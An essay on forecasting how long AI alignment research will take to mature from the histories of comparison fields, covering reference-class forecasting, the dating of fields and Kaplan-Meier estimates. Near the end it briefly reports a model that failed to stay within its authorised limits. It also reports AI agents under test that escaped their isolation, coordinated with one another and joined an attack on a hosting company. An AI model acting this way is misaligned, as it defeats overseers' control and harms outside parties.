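# Choosing historical fields to estimate how long AI alignment will take to mature

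## What it means to forecast from past cases

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Anyone planning this research needs a rough idea of how long it will take to mature, since a field that needs ten years calls for different funding and rules from one that needs fifty. The time is hard to estimate from the research itself because nobody yet knows which open problems are the hard ones. Planners can get a starting figure from how long past fields took to mature. Cryptography, computer security, molecular biology and bioethics, for example, each began with a few scattered researchers and became disciplines with shared methods. A past field used for such an estimate is called a comparison field.

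A planner who estimates how long alignment will take from the history of other fields is taking what forecasters call the outside view, which means predicting a case from similar past cases. The inside view is a forecast from the details of the case itself. For alignment, that would mean listing the open problems, guessing how long each will take and adding up the guesses. The outside view starts with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to predict it, and looks at how those cases turned out. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) gives the example of guessing whether a particular family, the Renzettis, owns a pet. The forecaster starts with the 62 percent of American households that do, then adjusts that figure using what they know about the Renzettis.

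### The curriculum team

Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, traces the distinction to a textbook project of his own. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgment and decision making. His team for writing the textbook included several experienced teachers, some of his students, and Seymour Fox, an expert on curricula and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year, the team had written a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters and had run a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

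He next asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same point onwards. Fox could think of quite a few, and said about 40 percent of them had never finished. The rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman asked how his own team compared, and Fox ranked it a little below average. The team argued for a few minutes and carried on as before. It finished the textbook eight years later, but by then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

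Minutes earlier, Fox had written down a number close to everyone else's, although he already knew how the other teams had fared. He had never connected the two. Kahneman's explanation for the team's error is that its members extrapolated from their first chapters, which were easier than the later ones and written when commitment was probably at its peak. They could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that would slow them down. Each such event was improbable, but in a long project some of them were likely to happen. An outside view allows for these delays without anyone having to predict them, because the other teams' records already include similar ones.

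Fox's forecast of seven to ten years applied only to teams that finish, and 40 percent never did. If the finishers were spread evenly over those three years, a team's chance of being done, counting the teams that never finished, would reach one half only after about nine and a half years. Forecasts based on histories of research can make the same mistake of leaving out the failures, because historians seldom write about fields that died out.

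The story is weak evidence for the outside view, because Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke and Fox was answering from memory. The same mistake appears in experiments. In one by the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross, which the discussion forum LessWrong summarises, Japanese students expected on average to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar tasks in the past, the average answer was also one day before the deadline. Like Fox, the students knew of past cases that would have given a better forecast, but did not use them.

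### From finished projects to an uplift

Reference-class forecasting turns Kahneman's question to Fox into a procedure. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford scholar of large projects, has done more than anyone to put it into use, and the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) gives its three steps in plain form:

1. Find a sample of past, similar projects. Twenty to thirty are usually enough to start with, and more are better.
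2. Establish how each of them turned out, which gives a distribution of outcomes.
3. Use the distribution to correct the estimate for the new project, with a further adjustment if that project is more or less risky than the others.

In the textbook story, the other curriculum teams were the sample, Fox's figures of 40 percent and seven to ten years were the distribution, and "a little below average" was the adjustment. Optimism can return during the adjustment, because almost every team can think of reasons why it is better than its predecessors. In the Edinburgh report, Flyvbjerg advises adjusting only on objective evidence.

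The method was first used in practice in British transport, where roads and railways often cost more than the estimates ministers use to approve them. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes how Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi gathered records of completed projects for the UK Department for Transport in 2004, sorted them into categories such as roads and rail, and calculated how much to raise new estimates in each category. The department and the Treasury adopted the method that summer.

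The percentage that a planner adds to the estimate is called an uplift. To calculate it, the planner first finds the overrun of each finished project by dividing the actual cost by the estimated cost and subtracting one. A road estimated at £50 million that cost £60 million has an overrun of 0.2, or 20 percent. Both figures must use the same price level, and the estimate must exclude any reserve for risk. The planner then sorts the projects by overrun. If 80 percent of them overran by 37 percent or less, a planner who adds 37 percent to a new estimate has, going by past experience, an 80 percent chance of staying within budget. Let F(u) be the share of past projects whose overrun was at most u. A planner willing to accept a probability p of overspending picks the uplift u at which F(u) = 1 − p and multiplies the estimate by (1 + u) to get the budget.

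The uplifts in recent British guidance come from Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). Oxford Global Projects is a consultancy whose database now includes Flyvbjerg's. It had cost records from 202 British road projects, and it gave separate uplifts for the three stages at which officials approve a scheme. The table applies these uplifts to a road estimated to cost £100 million.

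| Approval stage | Mean overrun | Median overrun | 80th percentile | £100m plus the mean | £100m plus the 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline business case | 46% | 18% | 98% | £146m | £198m |
| Outline business case | 23% | 18% | 54% | £123m | £154m |
| Full business case | 20% | 18% | 37% | £120m | £137m |

Planners use the mean when they weigh a scheme's costs against its benefits. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (May 2024) sets the uplifts for roads at 46, 23 and 20 percent, so the promoter of this road would enter £146 million at the earliest stage and £120 million just before construction. The department has since issued a newer edition.

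The median column shows that the typical road overran by 18 percent, whichever stage the estimate came from. Further planning made very large overruns rarer but did not reduce the typical one. Oxford Global Projects had not expected this. One explanation it offers is that planners anchor on their first figure and then adjust it only slightly. The gap between a typical outcome and a bad one can be wider still. Among 5,303 IT projects, the median overrun was zero and the mean was 42 percent. A forecast based only on the usual duration or cost therefore misses most of the risk.

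### How far to trust the transport figures

The evidence on accuracy is favourable, though thinner than those sample sizes suggest. Oxford Global Projects reviewed studies of dams, buildings, chemical plants and wind farms and concluded that the method gives better forecasts than conventional estimating. In the largest of these studies, Bayram and Al-Jabouri found that it improved cost forecasts for 420 building projects in Turkey, especially in the early stages. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that it outperformed two standard project control techniques across 56 projects.

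Other parts of the review are weaker evidence. Two of the studies used nine and ten offshore wind farms, fewer than the 20 projects that Oxford Global Projects treats as a minimum. They found that the method raises the chance of delivering on time and on budget, but a larger budget and a later deadline would do that without any forecasting skill. The firm also has an interest in the answer, since it sells the method and holds the data.

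Bert De Reyck and colleagues studied British rail projects for the Department for Transport's *Optimism Bias Study*. They recommend percentage uplifts to cost estimates in the early stages and a detailed assessment of the project's own risks later, because cost forecasts at Network Rail, the owner of the railway, were quite accurate after such an assessment. On their evidence, the inside view becomes more reliable as a project takes shape. A review panel argued in the department's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026) that corrections for optimism are "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects". A single uplift adds the same percentage for a tunnel through bad ground as for one through good rock, and the panel wants evidence that distinguishes such cases.

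De Reyck's result favours the outside view for alignment, since the field is at an early stage and nobody has a detailed plan. But the lack of a plan also rules out the uplift. An uplift corrects an existing estimate, and alignment has no planned completion time to multiply by 1.2. Forecasters have to use the durations of past cases directly, as Fox did.

Oxford Global Projects considers any sample under 20 too small for proper reference-class forecasting. It had only three projects for delays on British bridges and tunnels, and it gave no figures for them. A comparison of alignment with cryptography, computer security, molecular biology and bioethics has only four cases.

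An estimate from a modest sample can change a lot as cases are added. The Department for Transport's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004) put the median overrun for rail at 40 percent, based on 46 projects. By 2020 the sample had grown to 355 and the median had fallen to 19 percent, though the mix of projects may have changed too. Even the 2004 sample was more than ten times the size of the one available for alignment.

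Suppose alignment and the four fields were all drawn from one pool, with nothing to indicate which would take longest. Alignment would then have a one in five chance of taking longer than all four fields and a one in five chance of taking less time than any of them. The range from the shortest to the longest field would therefore have only a 60 percent chance of including the time alignment takes. With 202 road projects instead of four fields, the chance would be 99 percent.

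A large sample also lets forecasters test whether cases belong in the same class. Oxford Global Projects compared the overruns of 94 bridges with those of 75 tunnels, found no significant difference and pooled the two groups. For roads, most of its tests showed that British costs behaved differently from foreign ones, so it recommended a separate British class. Cryptography and bioethics are only one case each, so whether they belong in the same class as alignment is a matter of judgment.

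### One case, many classes

That judgment is difficult because every case belongs to many classes at once, and the outcome can have a different frequency in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), John Venn supposed that nine out of ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, and that nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. The two frequencies support opposite answers about whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should go.

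Both figures can be correct, yet they lead to opposite advice. Better records of English people, or of consumptives, would not resolve the conflict. Records of consumptive English people would help, but Smith also has an age, an occupation and a family history. Each fact his doctor adds shrinks the class, until it contains only Smith and there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

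Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. However, narrowing a class tends to make its statistics less reliable, and sometimes two classes overlap and neither is the narrower. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this is a problem for everyone, not only for people who share Reichenbach's theory. Someone who thinks of probability as a reasonable degree of belief still has to decide which facts about Smith to take into account, and different choices yield different numbers.

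The disagreement can be as wide as Venn's in live cases. The comment thread *Meta question here* discusses cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The record is one of uniform failure if cryonics is classed with things that people believed would bring endless life, such as religious afterlives and the alchemists' elixir, but it looks much better if cryonics is classed with medical interventions that have an accepted scientific theory behind them. Everyday forecasts have a milder form of the problem. In a 2023 interview that the Conversable Economist blog reproduces, Kahneman calls the class for his textbook "pretty obvious", then wonders whether the class for a new film should be the director's earlier films or other films in the genre. He thought there was no single answer and advised looking at several classes to see whether they agree.

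Alignment resembles several older fields. Its researchers look for weaknesses that an opponent might exploit, as computer security researchers do. They also run experiments on mechanisms that nobody designed in detail, which is closer to molecular biology, and argue about what a system ought to do, which is closer to bioethics. All of these comparisons are fair, but the times these fields took to mature differ by decades.

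Two people can therefore both take the outside view, calculate correctly and still reach estimates decades apart. If each keeps answering the other's reference class with a different one, and they have no agreed way to choose, they are playing reference-class tennis. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who used it in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* to criticize the economist Robin Hanson's habit of forecasting AI from a short list of past jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky had made the underlying complaint to Hanson in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), writing that people usually pick their analogies after deciding on the answer.

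## Deciding when a field begins and when it is mature

A field's span is the number of years between when it began and when it became mature. For most fields, a historian could defend several choices for each date. People who agree on a comparison field can therefore still play reference-class tennis by arguing about its dates.

Even a field's members may disagree about when it began. Practitioners of foresight, the professional study of possible futures, discussed the question on a mailing list without reaching consensus, and a search of their literature did not settle it. *When Did It Start?* (2019) proposes 1945 as the best candidate.

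The end date is harder to set than the start date, because people mean different things by a mature field. Some may mean a field with university departments and steady grants, others a field with methods that engineers trust with people's lives. A field can have departments and grants for decades before it has such methods.

### Four milestones

No generally accepted scale of maturity exists. The four milestones below are a working scale for comparing alignment with older fields, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

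| Milestone | A field reaches it when |
|---|---|
| Self-sustaining field | it can attract money and researchers without depending on one small group of people or funders |
| Agreed definitions | its researchers define their central terms and goals precisely enough for separate groups to agree on whether a method meets them |
| Standard practice | people who did not invent its methods routinely use a common set of them, because their training, their employers or the law expects it |
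| Dependable results | its experts trust its standard methods to hold up in real use |

The definition of a self-sustaining field comes from Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who studied how ten technology fields got started. Fields do not always reach the milestones in this order. For example, masons built bridges that stood for centuries before anyone had a theory of stress.

The milestones can also be far apart, as in fusion power, the attempt to generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, count fusion as self-sustaining from 1955. An agreed definition of success followed in 1957, when the British engineer John Lawson published the conditions under which a reactor would produce more power than it uses. Yet as of October 2026, 71 years after the field became self-sustaining, no fusion plant sells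 electricity. RNA vaccines moved faster. Snodin and Kinniment count the field as self-sustaining from 2005, and regulators authorised the first RNA vaccines 15 years later, in December 2020.

For a planner who wants to know when people will be able to rely on alignment methods, the relevant span in a historical field ends when the field's results became dependable. A span that ends at an earlier milestone measures something else and is usually shorter.

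### Ten technology fields

Snodin and Kinniment did the study while Snodin was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, to learn how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining. They found no earlier study with quite that focus. Researchers who measure science tend to use citations and paper counts, but Snodin and Kinniment wanted to record events such as a new source of money or a first prototype.

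They looked for fields with a clear technological goal in which academic research played a large part. They favoured recent fields, and also large ones, partly because large fields were easier to research. They gathered data on reusable spaceflight and then dropped it, because engineers had mostly developed it outside universities. The ten that remained were artificial intelligence, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, DNA nanotechnology and four less familiar fields:

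- clean meat, which is meat grown from cells instead of animals;
- genetic circuits, which are sets of genes designed to make a cell behave like a simple electronic device;
- atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects atom by atom;
- Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a programme for repairing the damage that ageing does.

For each field, one of the two authors drew up a timeline, mostly from Wikipedia and web searches, and skimmed some papers or books. This usually took 10 to 20 hours. The same author recorded, year by year, whether each of 29 factors was present, such as a working prototype or funding that tolerated failure. Finally, the author picked an origin year, when someone first deliberately explored the technology, and an establishment year, when the field first became self-sustaining. According to the project's *Overview*, picking these dates took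 more subjective judgment than any other step.

A self-sustaining field was expected to have steady funding from varied sources, many research groups applying for it, and researchers who shared goals and agreed on the main problems. Quantum computing did not meet this standard in 1993, when a few theorists were working on it with general funding for basic science. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers, which would break widely used codes. By 1996 the US government was running workshops and asking for research proposals, and the field met the standard.

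| Field | Established | What decided the year |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries publicly admitted that they had reactor programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | Researchers met at the Dartmouth workshop and agreed on the field's aims |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers built the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
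| Genetic circuits | 2000 | *Nature* published the first two designed circuits that worked |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | Several groups were at work and the US began a national nanotechnology programme |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Clean meat | 2013 | Tasters ate a laboratory-grown burger at a televised event |

The eight fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years to become self-sustaining, with a median of 18. Genetic circuits were the fastest and clean meat was the slowest. Atomically precise manufacturing and the ageing programme had not become self-sustaining when Snodin wrote, although one was 31 years past its origin year and the other was 40.

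Unlike the eight successful fields, these two lacked a prototype. They also faced open resistance from mainstream scientists, which none of the eight faced when they were established. Funding did not distinguish the two groups, since all ten fields had at least a million dollars a year (in 1990 prices) of funding that tolerated failure. The eight had it before they became self-sustaining, and the other two had it for a decade or more.

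Snodin suggests reading these results as facts about "these 10 technology fields" and then thinking hard about whether they apply to any other. Large, ambitious technologies may take longer than most, so the spans may be too long for an ordinary field. But Snodin and his coauthors also found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress and then failed. They suspect that they knew about the two unfinished fields in the sample only through their contacts among effective altruists and futurists. The sample may therefore contain too few failures, as histories of research often do, and nobody knows which of these two biases is larger.

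### Moving the start date

Snodin and Kinniment date a field's beginning from when someone starts work on the technology, not from when someone first thinks of it. The two fields at the extremes of their list show how much this rule matters. Kinniment's *Clean Meat* records that Winston Churchill predicted in 1932 that people would one day grow the parts of an animal they wanted to eat. Willem van Eelen, a Dutch doctor, began trying to do it in the 1950s, and NASA began funding research on it, for long space flights, in about 1995. For the other field, Kinniment's *Genetic Circuits* goes back to 1949, when the biologist Max Delbrück described how a biochemical system could switch between two stable states. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding relevant work in 1997.

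The spans in the table end in the year each field was established, 2013 for clean meat and 2000 for genetic circuits. The start years in the middle row are those years minus the published spans of 63 and 5 years.

| Rule for the start date | Clean meat | Genetic circuits |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | 1932, a span of 81 years | 1949, a span of 51 years |
| First deliberate work | 1950, a span of 63 years | 1995, a span of 5 years |
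| Government money for practical research | 1995, a span of 18 years | 1997, a span of 3 years |

Clean meat was slower under all three rules, but the size of the gap depends on the rule. It is 30 years under the first-idea rule, 58 under the paper's rule, and 15 if government funding marks the start of a field.

A reader of the study suspected that it dated clean meat from the idea but genetic circuits from the first practical work. Snodin replied that the same rule applied to both, since van Eelen was working on meat in the 1950s and, as far as the authors knew, nobody worked on genetic circuits until much later. The rule is consistent, but it gives one man a lot of influence over when clean meat began. A history that Kinniment quotes describes van Eelen, a doctor in Amsterdam, as tinkering for decades and never working on the project full-time. His spare-time experiments are weak grounds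 for saying that a field existed in 1950, but it is hard to name a later year when it plainly began.

One disputed date can distort the mean. Dating the start of clean meat to 1995 instead of 1950 lowers the mean span of the eight established fields from 23.5 years to about 18, but lowers the median only from 18 to 17.5. The median is therefore the better choice for a handful of fields with uncertain dates, although it doesn't reflect the chance of a very long wait.

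### Moving the end date

Deciding that a field has become self-sustaining means judging that it could no longer have faded away. Snodin and Kinniment decided that clean meat could still have disappeared in 2010, though Snodin calls the case fairly borderline. Its researchers had published a widely reported plan for large-scale production in 2005, and *Time* had listed clean meat among the best ideas of 2009. But the Dutch government, the field's main funder for years, had just cut its support. By 2013 the field had about 30 laboratories, its first start-ups and a burger that tasters had eaten on television.

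The 1955 start date for fusion is a compromise. Research took off after a false report of success in 1951, and several countries declassified their work in 1958. Snodin and Kinniment chose a year about halfway between the two and said they were somewhat uncertain about it. An error of three years would hardly change the estimated length of fusion's history, but it would be more than half the whole span of genetic circuits.

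Snodin also saw a possible bias in the method, because the same person judged the establishment year and recorded the 29 factors. That person might have leaned towards a year in which several factors appeared at once. When Snodin tested how well the factors matched establishment at different delays, he found a suspicious spike at a delay of zero. Real turning points could also explain the spike, since Shor's discovery changed quantum computing almost overnight. To guard against the bias, an estimator can write down the test for a milestone before reading a field's history, then record the earliest and latest years that pass it.

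Counting papers gives a rule that is easy to repeat, but it does not remove the need for such judgments. Learning Planet Institute's *Quantifying the rise and fall of research fields* (2022) uses 1.5 million articles from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, to date 175 fields in physics, mathematics and computer science from each field's first article to its peak of activity. It found that all of them followed a similar curve of rise and fall. A peak is a poor sign of maturity, though, because activity can fall when a field has solved its problems or when researchers have given up on them. Using the first arXiv article as the start date also makes older fields look younger than they are, because the archive opened only in 1991.

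Snodin and Kinniment also tried to build a rule from paper counts, but gave it up. Their searches returned many irrelevant papers and probably missed early ones written before a field had settled on its vocabulary. They kept a simpler measure of early growth, the year in which a field either published 20 papers or began four years of rapid growth, whichever came first. For clean meat, that year was 2006, seven years before their own date for the field's establishment and three years before the Dutch government cut its subsidies.

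A field can also reach a milestone and later fall back. The authors date artificial intelligence to 1956 and stop their data on it in 1974, around the start of a long slump in funding. Snodin notes that one could argue that the field stopped being self-sustaining at some point between 1960 and 2000. A span measures only the time until a field first reaches a milestone.

### Fields that have not finished

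The median of 18 years covers only the eight fields that became self-sustaining. The other two are what statisticians call censored cases, because they are unfinished and we know only that their spans are longer than 31 and 40 years.

Leaving out unfinished cases makes fields seem to mature faster than they do. A field that needs 60 years is far more likely to be unfinished when someone collects the data than a field that needs ten, so the fields left out are mostly slow ones. Treating the two unfinished fields as if they had finished at 31 and 40 years would also underestimate the time to maturity, because they will take longer than that if they ever finish.

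The Kaplan-Meier method uses what is known about unfinished cases without guessing the rest. It moves through the years in order and stops whenever a field reaches the milestone. At each stop, it takes the fields still in the running just before that year and works out the share that did not finish then. Multiplying these shares together gives the proportion of fields still unfinished:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … , for every stop up to year t

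Here n is the number of fields that have reached a given age without maturing earlier, and d is the number that mature at that age. A field that has not yet matured counts in n only up to its present age. The table shows this calculation for the ten fields.

| Years since origin | Fields in the running | Fields that finish | Share still unfinished | Share established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 | 10% |
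| 16 | 9 | 2 | 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7 | 30% |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 | 40% |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 | 50% |
| 26 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3 | 70% |
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0/1 = 0 | 100% |

Half of the fields are established by year 19 and 70 percent by year 26. Without the two unfinished fields, the share at year 26 would be seven out of eight, or 88 percent. The mean would change more, falling from the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 31 years that Snodin reports to 23.5 years.

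The figures up to year 26 are solid for these ten fields, because both unfinished fields are older than that and so all ten outcomes at that age are known. The rest of the curve is much less reliable. After year 40 only clean meat is left, so the curve shows every field established by year 63. Snodin warns against taking this literally, because some fields will surely take longer than 65 years. If clean meat were dated from 1995 instead of 1950, the curve would reach 80 percent at year 26 and stop there, giving no estimate of when, or whether, the last fifth would be established.

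The method also assumes that an unfinished field has the same prospects as any other field that has lasted as long. This may overstate the prospects of atomically precise manufacturing and the ageing programme, given the resistance from scientists and the lack of prototypes. If neither ever becomes self-sustaining, the true curve levels off at 80 percent.

A young unfinished field has little effect on the result. Suppose the sample had an eleventh field, 12 years old and not yet self-sustaining. It would count at the five-year stop and then drop out of the calculation, and the share established by year 26 would still be about 70 percent. Counting it as a failure would lower that share to 64 percent, even though the field would still have 14 years to succeed.

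### Dating alignment

Alignment's start date also depends on whether we count from the idea or from the work on it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener expressed the idea in 1960, when he warned that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily stop should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Dating alignment from Wiener would be like dating clean meat from Churchill. Three later years are more plausible starting points.

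In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its first aim was to speed up AI, but he soon turned to the problem of making AI safe. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the problem to a much wider audience, including AI researchers and donors. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described the problem in terms of experiments that people could run on the machine-learning systems of the time.

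The year 2000 comes closest to Snodin and Kinniment's rule, because it marks the first deliberate work on alignment by people who made it their job. Its weakness, which the 1950 date for clean meat shares, is that for years only a few people did the work, outside universities and supported by private donations. Someone who thinks a field needs a research community will prefer 2014 or 2016.

Alignment is probably a self-sustaining field by late 2026, and 2023 is a reasonable date for when it became one. For years the field had depended heavily on one foundation, Open Philanthropy. By 2023 several competing AI companies had alignment teams, and that November the British government set up an institute to test advanced AI. If any one of these funders had withdrawn, the others would have kept the field going. The date is debatable because much of the money comes from a few companies that sell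 the systems under study. A reader of Snodin's post pointed out that a field can pass the test for being self-sustaining while its industrial funders bias the research, for example to avoid regulation.

| Start date | Event | Years to self-sustaining field (2023) | Years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds his institute | 23 | 26 |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | 9 | 12 |
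| 2016 | Researchers publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 7 | 10 |

If alignment started in 2016, it became self-sustaining faster than every field in Snodin and Kinniment's sample except genetic circuits. If it started in 2000, it was slower than five of the ten fields and faster than the other five. Their rule favours 2000, so the fairer reading is that alignment took about as long as the others. It looks exceptionally quick only if its early years are left out while those of clean meat are counted.

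Alignment researchers do not yet agree on definitions. They use the word "alignment" for several different goals, such as doing what a developer intends, doing what a user wants, or acting well towards people in general. They also have no accepted test of whether a system has the intended goals, so a company can report only how its model performed on particular evaluations.

Practice in AI alignment is partly standardised. Large AI companies commonly train their models on human ratings of the answers and test them for dangerous behaviour before release, though mostly by their own rules. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported a voluntary agreement among six companies on internal controls and an outside auditor.

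There is clear evidence that alignment methods do not yet give dependable results. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The tests caught the fault before release, but the company's training methods had not produced a model it could trust, and testing cannot be the only safeguard.

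A more serious incident happened that July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

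By the standard of dependable results, alignment has not yet matured. Reaching maturity will take more than 26, 12 or 10 years in total, depending on the start date, and the field's own history gives no upper limit. An estimate of the remaining time has to come from comparison fields, which should be dated by the same rule as alignment. For example, an estimate that dates alignment from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* should not date cryptography from the first use of ciphers.

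## How long cryptography and computer security took

Cryptography is the study of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, and computer security is the study of keeping computers and their data under their owners' control. People compare alignment with both because researchers in all three fields have to make claims about situations that nobody has tested. A cipher must withstand attacks its designer never thought of, and an aligned AI system must behave well in circumstances its developers did not foresee.

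Cryptography and computer security developed together, and many people have worked in both, but they suggest very different estimates of how long alignment will take to mature. Twenty-five years after their field opened to the public, cryptographers had an encryption standard that experts still trust. After 56 years of work, computer security researchers have nothing comparable for the computers most people use.

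### When cryptography began

People have written in cipher since antiquity, but the mathematical theory of ciphers dates from Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The paper proved that the one-time pad, a cipher already in use, is unbreakable. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the message except its length, however powerful her computers are, because the encrypted text could stand for any message of that length. But the pad is too cumbersome for most purposes because every message needs a new key as long as itself.

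Even 1949 is open to dispute. Whitfield Diffie notes in his *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (2015) that Shannon had already written up all of this work in a classified 1945 report.

A better start date for a field that outsiders could join is 1976, when Diffie and his Stanford colleague Martin Hellman published *New Directions in Cryptography*. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a key beforehand, perhaps by courier. A network of 1,000 users would need 499,500 keys, one for each pair. Diffie and Hellman proposed giving every user two keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone could encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key could read it. They had no complete system of this kind and called the problem largely open. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found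 one, now called RSA, within about a year.

Diffie and Hellman also complained that a nearly total government monopoly had discouraged people from working on ciphers, and they hoped to inspire others to join them. Van Oorschot, in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, credits them with setting the world on a new course. Because of government secrecy, the public learned only in 1997 that mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had worked out the same ideas by 1974. Secret work can make a field look younger than it is, and alignment research inside AI companies may have the same effect.

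The 1976 start date for cryptography corresponds to 2016 for alignment, because in both years researchers published a list of problems that outsiders could work on. The 2000 start date for alignment corresponds to Shannon's 1949 paper. Mixing the pairs gives absurd results. If alignment began in 2000 and took 25 years, as cryptography did from 1976, it would have matured in 2025.

### Defining a secure cipher

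Cryptographers needed a definition of security because a weak cipher is easy to mistake for a strong one. Diffie and Hellman observed that a simple procedure can turn readable text into an apparent jumble, but it takes hard work to show that someone could recover the meaning. For centuries, designers argued that their ciphers were secure by counting the possible keys. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 400 trillion trillion keys, yet newspaper readers solve these puzzles by looking for the most common letters. After many such failures, cryptographers gave up on mathematical arguments and judged a cipher by whether skilled attackers could break it.

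Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, two graduate students at Berkeley, supplied the missing definition. They wanted a way to play poker by telephone, but existing encryption schemes could not guarantee to hide a card's suit or colour. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982), they compared these schemes to covering one's face with a handkerchief, which hides a man's identity from strangers but not from his mother, and leaves his height and hair colour visible.

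Under their definition, roughly, an eavesdropper should be no better off for having seen the encrypted message. Suppose a company will send either "buy" or "sell", and a rival can be right 70 percent of the time by guessing "buy" without intercepting anything. The encryption is secure if intercepting the message cannot raise that figure by more than a negligible amount. In general, let p be the chance of guessing some fact about the message without seeing the encrypted text. No attacker with realistic computing power should be able to guess that fact from the encrypted text with a probability above p + ε, where ε is negligibly small. This must hold for every fact that is easy to compute from the message.

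RSA in its original form fails this test because it always turns the same message into the same encrypted text. The rival can encrypt "buy" and "sell" with the company's published key and see which result matches the encrypted message. In Goldwasser and Micali's solution, each 0 or 1 in the message has many possible encryptions, and the sender picks one at random.

They then proved that their scheme meets the definition if a certain problem in number theory is hard, because anyone who could break the scheme could also solve that problem. The problem is to tell whether a number leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by the product of two large unknown primes. Carl Friedrich Gauss discussed it in 1801, and nobody has found a fast way to solve it.

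I date the definition to 1984, when the journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption*, appeared with the full proof. The conference paper appeared in 1982, and *Proofs Probable*, in Communications of the ACM, gives 1983. The definition could also be dated to 1986, when Robert Sloan showed in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* that three rival definitions were essentially equivalent, so researchers who had started from different ones could agree. The definition covers only attackers who eavesdrop. In the early 1990s, cryptographers added stronger definitions for attackers who can trick a recipient into decrypting chosen texts.

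### From DES to AES

The US government adopted a public cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. A DES key is 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. The letter-swapping cipher has far more, but DES hides the patterns that make that cipher easy to break, so the practical way to break DES was to try the keys one by one. A government workshop in 1977 judged 56 bits acceptable and 64 better, but Diffie and Hellman continued to argue that 56 was too few. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) recounts how later events proved them right. In 1997 volunteers with thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days. A purpose-built machine needed 56 hours in 1998, and the record halved in early 1999.

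Smid led the search for a replacement at NIST, the US standards agency, just after a different approach had failed. In 1993 the government had offered industry a secret cipher called Skipjack, in a chip that let officials recover the keys with a court order. Few companies wanted it, and in 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found a flaw in the key-recovery system. For the new standard, NIST asked cryptographers around the world to submit designs and attack each other's. It accepted 15 candidates in August 1998, according to its *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. In 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* is dated 26 November 2001.

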